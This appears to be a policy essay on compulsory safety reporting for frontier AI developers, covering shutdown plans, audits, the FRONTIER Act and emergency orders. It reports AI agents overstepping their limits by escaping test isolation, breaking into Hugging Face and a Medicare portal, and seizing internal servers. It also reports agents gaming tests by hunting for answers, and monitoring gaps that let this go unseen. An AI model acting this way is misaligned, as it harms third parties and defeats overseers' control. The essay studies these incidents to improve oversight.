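A shutdown switch is also a security risk. In the June debate recorded by Hansard, an MP said that Norway and Denmark had found remote kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have disabled their public transport. A switch that can stop a model used by 40 hospitals is equally attractive to an enemy. The American bill reduces this danger by leaving the controls with the company, so an attacker would have to deceive or break into the company rather than take over a government console.

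Sponsors of these measures can reply that dependence on a model makes a shutdown plan more necessary. If the model in those hospitals began to give dangerous advice, the company would have to stop it whatever the law said, either by a procedure it had rehearsed or by one it improvised. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), said that brakes are the reason cars go fast, meaning that people will trust a powerful technology more readily if somebody can control it.

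The reply is convincing only if the hospitals have a fallback. The federal bill suggests an earlier version of the model, which would keep the service going but might have the same fault if the company trained both the same way. A different company's model avoids that problem but costs more to keep ready. Otherwise the hospitals need nurses who still know how to do the work without the model. A shutdown filing should therefore name the essential services that use the model, how much notice each one needs, and when each last practised working for a day without the model.

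## How officials could check a report and act on it

If a shutdown filing states that a hospital last practised a day without the model in October, an official can call the hospital to check. Most of what a developer would report is harder to check because the evidence is inside the company. Officials would need ways to get that evidence, and some legal power to act if they found a problem.

### What each kind of check can confirm

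Government testers can check a claim about what a model can do by repeating the test. If the imagined company reports that its half-trained model broke into four of ten practice systems, testers can run the same exercises with better tools and see whether the number rises to seven. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews set up a process of this kind. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the order involves the federal government in development before the most advanced models reach the public. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the order calls for a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability.

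A test covers only the copy the developer hands over. A company might submit the version it plans to sell while its own researchers use a stronger one. Testers can partly guard against this by computing a hash of the model they test, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the model's weights change. An inspector can then compare it with the hashes of the copies running inside the company. Testing also can't show who has access to the weights, or whether staff halt training when an alarm goes off.

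Some dangers have no agreed test that officials could repeat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even hacking and biological weapons capabilities. The framework would have left a government centre to develop these methods later with the companies it was evaluating.

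An outside auditor can examine the company as well as the model. It can read the access logs, confirm that the company ran the tests it reported, and ask why more people have the weights than the report states. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities also chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Banning fees that depend on the result helps, but the auditor still has a reason to please a company that could hire it again. Licensing auditors lets officials remove bad ones, and officials could go further by assigning auditors to companies themselves.

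The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors full-time at nuclear plants. They can walk around without an appointment, and the commission normally moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. At an AI company, a resident inspector could watch an unannounced shutdown drill or sit in when the safety team objects to a launch. But resident inspectors can miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that had built up over years while inspectors were on site.

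Regular interviews with staff, which Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024, are an easy way to find out whether people inside a company believe its filing. Suppose the company files a 20% chance that its next model will cross a threshold. An official could ask ten engineers separately for their own estimates, and if most of them said 60%, the company would need to explain the difference. Interviews are less likely to uncover a problem that few people know about. If a fifth of the staff know about a problem and would admit it when asked, ten interviews with randomly chosen staff have an 89% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only 1% know, the chance is about 10%.

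Whistleblowers can reveal such secrets even when officials don't know whom to ask. But officials can't count on one coming forward, especially if employees could lose their jobs and valuable shares by speaking up. The lack of a whistleblower is therefore poor evidence that a report is accurate.

Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency already risks up to five years in prison. This deters lies about facts, such as the date of a drill. It deters false predictions much less, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company didn't believe its own prediction. If a company reported a 5% chance that a model would gain some capability, an internal memo estimating 40% would be strong evidence against it. Companies may therefore tell their staff not to write such memos, and would then understand their own models less well. Officials could reduce this temptation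 by requiring companies to keep the working papers behind each prediction.

### What happened when banks had to file similar plans

Large American banks already file something much like a shutdown plan. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required each to explain how it could go bankrupt without a public rescue or bringing down other firms. In these plans, usually called living wills, a bank lists its important subsidiaries and the services they share, estimates how much cash each subsidiary would need in a crisis, and explains which businesses it would sell or close. It publishes a summary and keeps the rest confidential.

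The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans. If they agree that a plan is not credible, the bank must fix it by a deadline. If it doesn't, the regulators can make it hold more capital or restrict its growth, and eventually order it to sell parts of its business.

The biggest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest and most interconnected banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan, for example, could not adequately estimate how much cash its main subsidiaries would need. The agencies disagreed about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, so those two did not face the October deadline set for the other five.

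By December, four of the five had made the necessary corrections. Wells Fargo had not, and the agencies barred it from setting up international banking units or buying nonbank companies. It submitted another revision and passed in April 2017.

The banks probably would not have made these repairs so quickly if regulators had only been able to receive the plans. But four years passed between the first filings and the first joint rejections, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then.

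It is also unclear how useful banks' resolution plans would be in a real collapse. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a sale to UBS instead. A model's shutdown plan is easier to test because the developer can rehearse stopping the model, which a bank cannot do with its own bankruptcy.

Well-informed officials may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

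### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed attempt in Congress to link checks on developers' reports to a power to act. Its main sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to both their own announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the date as June 2026. The law firm may have confused the bill with a 269-page discussion draft that the same sponsors released on June 4, which Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) describes.

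The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
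| Large | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register; normally send Commerce quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

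A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A company that had spent $12 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, and if it never released a model, it would have to report only incidents.

No developer in any tier would have to predict capabilities or file a shutdown plan. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and might try to add these two. That would probably cause a dispute, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this rule-making power "narrow".

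### Audits and verifiers

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The verifier would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. It could see unredacted records and interview staff, and its work would cover models that the company uses only internally.

Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much looser than the fixed limits that Wasil and colleagues proposed. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year but could cause a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $100 billion, and the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 20%. A model with a 10% yearly chance would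 pass, even if the company could cut the risk a hundredfold with a cheap filter and had not done so.

The wording allows a verifier to apply the standard this crudely, though a sensible one wouldn't. A duty to take every reasonable precaution would prevent this, because a company couldn't use a model's large benefits to excuse a missing filter.

The verifier would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. Commerce could demand extra assessments, including after an incident. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

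Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled. This would be the main penalty for careless work, because the bill makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits. Commerce would depend heavily on verifiers, since the bill gives it no inspectors of its own or subpoena power.

### Incident reports under the bill

Any frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Unlike the state laws, the bill covers theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. It also covers loss of control without injury, but doesn't define "loss of control", so a model that briefly escapes from a test environment might or might not count.

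Commerce could settle this by regulation, though perhaps not soon. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

Members of the public, including employees, could also send Commerce confidential reports. Under the bill, the under secretary "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so employees would have no assurance that anyone would read theirs. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had provisions to protect whistleblowers. The July bill has none, so employees who send reports would get no new protection against dismissal.

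Under the bill, a developer could not knowingly mislead the public in the report it publishes with a new model, or misrepresent its response to a verifier. These bans don't cover incident reports or the confidential summaries of internal risk, so prosecutors would have to rely on the general law against lying to federal agencies. Most violations of the reporting and audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

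### The emergency order

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training, release or internal use, and would normally extend to modified versions. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer disobey it, which would probably include the imagined company's cloud partner.

Suppose the Secretary serves the company with an order on November 1:

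1. The order takes effect immediately as a provisional order. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and can skip the usual warning and chance to fix the problem if the danger is too urgent.
2. By November 4, the Secretary must send the order and its preliminary basis to four congressional committees.
3. By November 11, the company may ask for a hearing inside the department. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order and decide within 30 days of the request.
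4. By December 16, the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings.
5. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. The company may challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

The Secretary must lift an order once the company meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day. A company that earns $55 million a day from a model might be able to afford that, but an executive who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

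The power is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), and it counts such a risk as imminent if it is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. On a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that currently carries a material risk of harm on that scale. A court might well read the definition more narrowly, but the company couldn't get a ruling for weeks.

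Officials would have much weaker tools for less serious problems. A developer must describe how it is responding to a verifier's recommendations, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to carry them out. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early. Bank regulators restricted Wells Fargo's expansion over a bad plan without closing the bank. Commerce could similarly stop a company from starting a larger training run until it had fixed a known fault.

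### An official or a judge

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, has a similar threshold for suspending a model, but the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. According to CNA, the draft bars every other agency from suspending a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and could take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as it didn't depend on the result. Like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, they would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

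Asking a judge first would not necessarily be slow, because federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side if the emergency is serious enough. But the judge might have to decide overnight whether a test result shows a real danger, with little time to find an independent expert. If the judge simply trusted the department, the review would add little protection, but insisting on firmer proof might leave a dangerous model running. The case for asking a judge first is still fairly strong, because an official who has to defend the evidence in court the same day is less likely to act on a grudge.

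A draft Senate bill would apparently let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let the company go to court afterwards. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based on Senate aides and others close to the talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power officials should have and who should run the safety tests. They had not published any text by mid-September, so the details may have changed. A power limited to blocking releases would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

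### The June 2026 suspension

The main argument for these checks is that officials might use an emergency power for the wrong reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. CNA reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks and involved the company's most advanced models. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

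This history doesn't show that the June directive was a punishment. The models may have posed a real danger, and officials sometimes have good reasons to keep their evidence secret. But outsiders can't easily tell a secret order meant to protect the public from one meant to hurt a company that has annoyed the president. Other developers may therefore avoid quarrels with the administration, even over safety.

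The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem by requiring officials to give their reasons to the company and to Congress, and by letting the company see the information behind the order at its hearing. But the Secretary would only have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order early. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June suspension without the public seeing the reasons for it. No court could review it during that time unless the company challenged the law itself as unconstitutional.

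The bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this limit depends on the reason for the restriction, an official who restricted foreigners' access for another stated reason, such as protecting American technology, could argue that the bill's safeguards didn't apply.

Congress could fix these faults and still let the government act quickly. It could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but make the order expire after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. It could require a public summary of the reasons within the same week, with secret evidence going only to the judge and the relevant committees. It could close the gap by applying these rules to any order that has the effect of suspending a frontier model, whatever reason officials gave. It could also require a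 second agency to agree, as the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must both do before rejecting a bank's plan. But that would be a weak safeguard if the same president could dismiss the heads of both agencies, so review by a judge matters more.

### Prospects after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has had little time to advance. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package including the bill could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Crowell & Moring reported that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

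The July bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois in particular. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a different version that would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

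According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The change on state laws could lose her some Republican votes, because a single national standard was one of the sponsors' main arguments for the July bill.

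She may need those votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If all the Democrats voted in favour, 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them.

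AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not settled on the core ideas for a final law and disagreed about whether to override state laws. But Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed laws. A law on incident reports and audits looks more likely to pass than one on emergency orders, since reporting already has bipartisan support and does not require Congress to decide who may stop a model.

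For now, the main federal alternative is the voluntary accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP reports that its measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety.

The accord could still be useful, because companies can start working with auditors without waiting for Congress and may learn which kinds of audit find real problems. But a company can stop cooperating when an auditor's findings would cost it money, which is when officials would most need to see them. A voluntary accord also can't restrict what the government does, so it doesn't legally protect the companies that signed it from another directive like the one in June.

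## What the reports would have told officials before the incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged incidents that had happened days or months earlier. No American law required these disclosures at the time, so they can't show how well a reporting requirement works. A rougher test is to use the known dates to work out what an honest report from each company would have contained before its incident, given what the company knew then.

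### What happened, and who knew when

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, looking for the test answers. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and told the public the next day.

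In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. A security alert followed on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal server. Staff took the server offline, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.

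US officials heard about the attack quickly. Paganini (2026), citing Reuters, writes that the FBI was alerted well before OpenAI realised what had happened. An unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach.

Australia waited much longer to be notified. On June 18 (June 19 in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer. It read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company emailed the government on September 10, and Prime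 Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the government was told | When the public learned | Start of incident to public disclosure |
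|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after warning signs from May | FBI before OpenAI knew; OpenAI in contact from about July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | 10 days |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
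| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | 3 to 5 months |

OpenAI is the main source for what it knew and when. Outside investigators spent a total of six days on its premises, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered June 26 to July 13 and that they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, starting on July 7. Neither period includes May, when staff first saw something wrong.

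### Would a capability prediction have warned anyone?

A forecast in the spring that OpenAI's next models would be able to break into a technology company would have been correct, but it might not have surprised anyone. According to KQED, Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

Officials could not have learned from a capability prediction that these agents would attack Hugging Face without being asked, because such a prediction covers only what a model can do. An official who read that a model had a 70% chance of acquiring the skills for such an attack would probably have worried about criminals using the released model. The sensible response would have been to warn hospitals and banks. The official would probably not have asked whether the company's own tests were safe to run.

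Anthropic had already warned publicly about this behaviour. In April it described how a researcher had challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. Business Standard reports that the model did so, then took further steps that nobody had requested to reach the wider internet. Three months later OpenAI was still relying on isolation to contain agents with their safeguards off. Even one of the outside investigators, an expert on this kind of risk, titled a post on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A confidential filing with the same warning might have had no more effect than Anthropic's published one.

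A more useful filing would have predicted how often models misbehave. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that the model had probed off-limits parts of its environment more often as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. If OpenAI had made these measurements in May or June, it could have forecast trouble.

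The number of break-ins depends on how many runs there are as well as the rate per run. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If there were two billion runs, and an agent entered an outside system without permission once in every 100 million, there would be 20 break-ins. Almost any test small enough for a person to read through would show none of them. A developer should therefore forecast the number of break-ins expected across all its runs in the next quarter.

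No plausible capability prediction would have helped Australia. The portal was an old system holding mostly aggregate statistics, and breaking into it probably required much less skill than any national-security threshold would set. Australian officials also wouldn't have seen a report filed in Washington unless someone had passed it on.

### Would a description of safety procedures have exposed the faulty tests?

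OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated, so an honest report would have reassured officials. Anthropic's report on its misconfigured tests would also have been reassuring, because the company would have described the configuration it intended. To find such mistakes, someone has to try to escape the test environment, as OpenAI now has its own models do.

A more detailed filing might have prompted better questions. The creators of OpenAI's hacking test had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another. A good reviewer might have asked what a very persistent model does when it can't finish its task, though that question is easy to think of in hindsight.

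A more obvious question is who was reading the agents' reasoning during tests. An official who asked it could have found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring without any technical insight. Before the attack, the company had mostly monitored the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to research tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

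OpenAI may also have left out an easy precaution. In preliminary experiments after the attack, giving models the instructions and software setup from its coding product cut the rate at which they attacked systems outside the test by more than 99%. Officials looking for reasonable precautions that a company had missed could have asked why the tests used simpler instructions.

A safety case would have been much more useful to officials than a description. Suppose OpenAI had filed the claim that models under test cannot reach the internet and, as Ortega proposes, had to report within 24 hours anything that weakened it. OpenAI would then have had to report the team's late May observation by about May 27, 45 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. This assumes that the team knew about the claim and told someone, which is generous, because OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents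 still did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

In the Medicare case, even a plain description could have helped. OpenAI had deliberately given the agent internet access, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. If OpenAI had reported that it let such agents use live government websites, an official could have objected without having to find a hidden fault.

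### Would a tested shutdown plan have shortened the events?

A shutdown plan would not have shortened the break-in at Hugging Face, which ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. The Medicare breach took about an hour, and OpenAI recorded it weeks later.

A faster shutdown could have made a real difference on July 19, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 (all times are UTC). At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. If OpenAI had already had its present rule of pausing when a serious alert is unresolved after 30 minutes, and had needed another 30 minutes to stop every copy, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets.

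OpenAI took until the end of July to stop the rest of the model family. Its staff reported all the family's work shut down by July 23, and the company stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version. A current inventory would probably have shortened this by several days. OpenAI's report describes no further attack on outsiders in that period, so the delay seems to have done little practical harm.

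Before the attack, OpenAI could have stopped the tests but chose to continue. On June 27 staff let the run carry on, and in July the company resumed the tests two days after finding a serious compromise. Being able to shut down within 30 minutes does not help if staff decide not to do it. The rule for restarting is the part of a shutdown plan that might have prevented the attack. If the head of safety had needed to approve a written account of the cause before July 7, someone would have had to explain why agents had seized a server, though it is uncertain whether the tests would have stayed off.

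### What prompt incident reports could have done

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the Hugging Face attack. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in the law, Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached much the same view about all three state laws in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They object that a company often has to report an incident only once it knows that the incident shows deception or greater catastrophic risk, although officials need the report to find that out.

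A broader duty could have given officials several weeks' notice. Under a seven-day limit like the one in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a company that saw agents evading its controls on May 26 would have had to report this by June 2, more than five weeks before the attack. A report on the compromise found on July 5 would have been due on July 12, by which time the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 72-hour limit would have made it due on July 8, three days before the attack.

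How officials would have used a June report is conjecture, but the most useful step would have been to ask other developers whether they had seen anything similar. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, and Google's incident happened in May. OpenAI agents also hijacked a German website in May, a case Reuters first reported in September, according to Mission Local. If the companies had noticed these incidents at the time, one office could have had reports from three developers by early June. It could then have seen a pattern that no company could have found in its own records, and warned everyone who ran such tests.

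A duty to report incidents is more promising than any of the three disclosures, but it depends on companies noticing the incidents. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia, and the public heard 14 days after that. A 72-hour limit starting on August 12 would have brought the notice to Australia forward by 26 days but would not have shortened the first 55. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. A reporting duty should therefore come with a duty to look for incidents, for example by searching each month's runs for contact with outside systems.

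OpenAI said on September 25 that it had notified dozens of third parties, including government bodies. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that the affected American agencies included the Commerce Department, which would receive incident reports under Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* covers California's summaries of risk from internal use, which could give officials some of this information sooner. A summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned what OpenAI's staff saw in May, though the public can't see whether it did.

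A first report need not be long. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the company is still dealing with an incident and a full account later. The full account should cover how long detection took and whether the company had seen similar incidents before. A list of similar incidents would have included the May events, which the outside investigators' inquiry did not cover. METR also suggests starting with narrow investigations that establish basic facts quickly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

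A notice also helps only if someone reads it. OpenAI sent its email about Medicare to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email was sent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese was angry at OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

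## The arguments for and against compulsory disclosure

Four weeks passed between OpenAI's recording of the Medicare breach and its email to the Australian government. Delays like that make compulsory reporting attractive, but a law that also covered predictions, safety procedures and shutdown plans would need a broader justification. The case for one depends on four claims:

1. Developers learn of dangerous capabilities before governments do.
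2. Officials can use the extra time.
3. Companies will not reliably provide the information voluntarily.
4. Reporting costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

### Who finds out first

The US government paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons and satellites, so it knew what they could do. Private companies pay for frontier AI, and CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University) describes critical information about it as "siloed in private companies". A developer may have a model for months before anyone outside can use it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models, as an example of how far behind officials can fall.

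The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that developers often don't know what their models can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) want developers to report to government, but they also explain how a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Skills can appear suddenly (though they note that researchers dispute this), nobody can test for every skill, and customers may retrain a released model on their own data. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that a company must deploy a model to a million people "before you discover some of the things that it can do".

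The first claim is strong for unreleased models, which only the developer can examine, and weaker for released ones, where a customer may be the first to notice a new skill. It also supports some disclosures better than others. If skills do appear suddenly, officials will learn more from tests during training than from a prediction made beforehand.

### What officials could do with the time

Governments hold information that AI companies need to assess some risks. For example, a company cannot easily judge whether its model gives dangerous answers about nuclear weapons, because much of the information needed to check those answers is classified. According to CSET, the US National Nuclear Security Administration already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Earlier notice of a model's expected capabilities would give such agencies time to prepare tests, and would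 let other agencies warn the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

The time officials have to respond to a new capability runs out when somebody else gets it. Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how long this has taken. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights publicly. DeepMind seems to have built a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Outsiders took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If a company reported only when it announced a model, officials might have anywhere from a week to two years. A prediction filed before a six-month training run would add six months, which would matter most in a case like LLaMA's.

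It is much less certain that officials would use the time well. Kolt and colleagues think a government body needs four things before it can handle these reports: secure storage, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. An agency with secure storage but no technical staff, for example, could not assess the reports it held. If an agency had a 70% chance of having each of the four, and they were unrelated, it would have a 24% chance of having them all.

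OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework tries to deal with this by having Congress first give money, staff and classified computers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Only then would Congress require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before public release. That order is sensible for tests, which need a lot of expertise, but developers could start submitting one-page notices of planned training runs much sooner.

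### Would companies report without a law?

A company that reports alone takes a risk its competitors avoid. Suppose there are two developers, and filing a report costs a developer $3 million in lost sales and embarrassment but saves the other $4 million by helping it avoid the same mistake. If both report, each gains $1 million. But each does better by not reporting, whatever the other does, so neither reports.

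Kolt and colleagues suggest two ways to fix this without a law. The first is reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute reports receive them. Each company then gains $1 million if both report, and nothing if it stays silent. But if each expects the other to stay silent, neither will want to report. The second is a deposit that companies pay when they join and get back gradually as they take part in good faith. If a company that stays silent loses a deposit of more than $3 million, each does better by reporting, whatever the other does.

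Voluntary reciprocal sharing, in which a company files reports in order to see its competitors' reports, is a good answer to the claim that only compulsion works, but it has limits. A company can refuse to join, and the company with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse. Reciprocity also works only for information that competitors want. A developer would like to know how criminals got around a rival's filter, but it has little use for the rival's shutdown plan. The public benefits from disclosure of that plan but has no report of its own to offer in exchange.

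Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have given this view some support by voluntarily publishing alarming findings about their own models. But a company that reports voluntarily chooses what to say and when, and the long delays in 2026 involved events that embarrassed the companies. OpenAI itself argues in its blueprint that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". It may believe this for public-spirited reasons, but it would also benefit from a law that made its rivals disclose as much as it does.

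### What reporting costs

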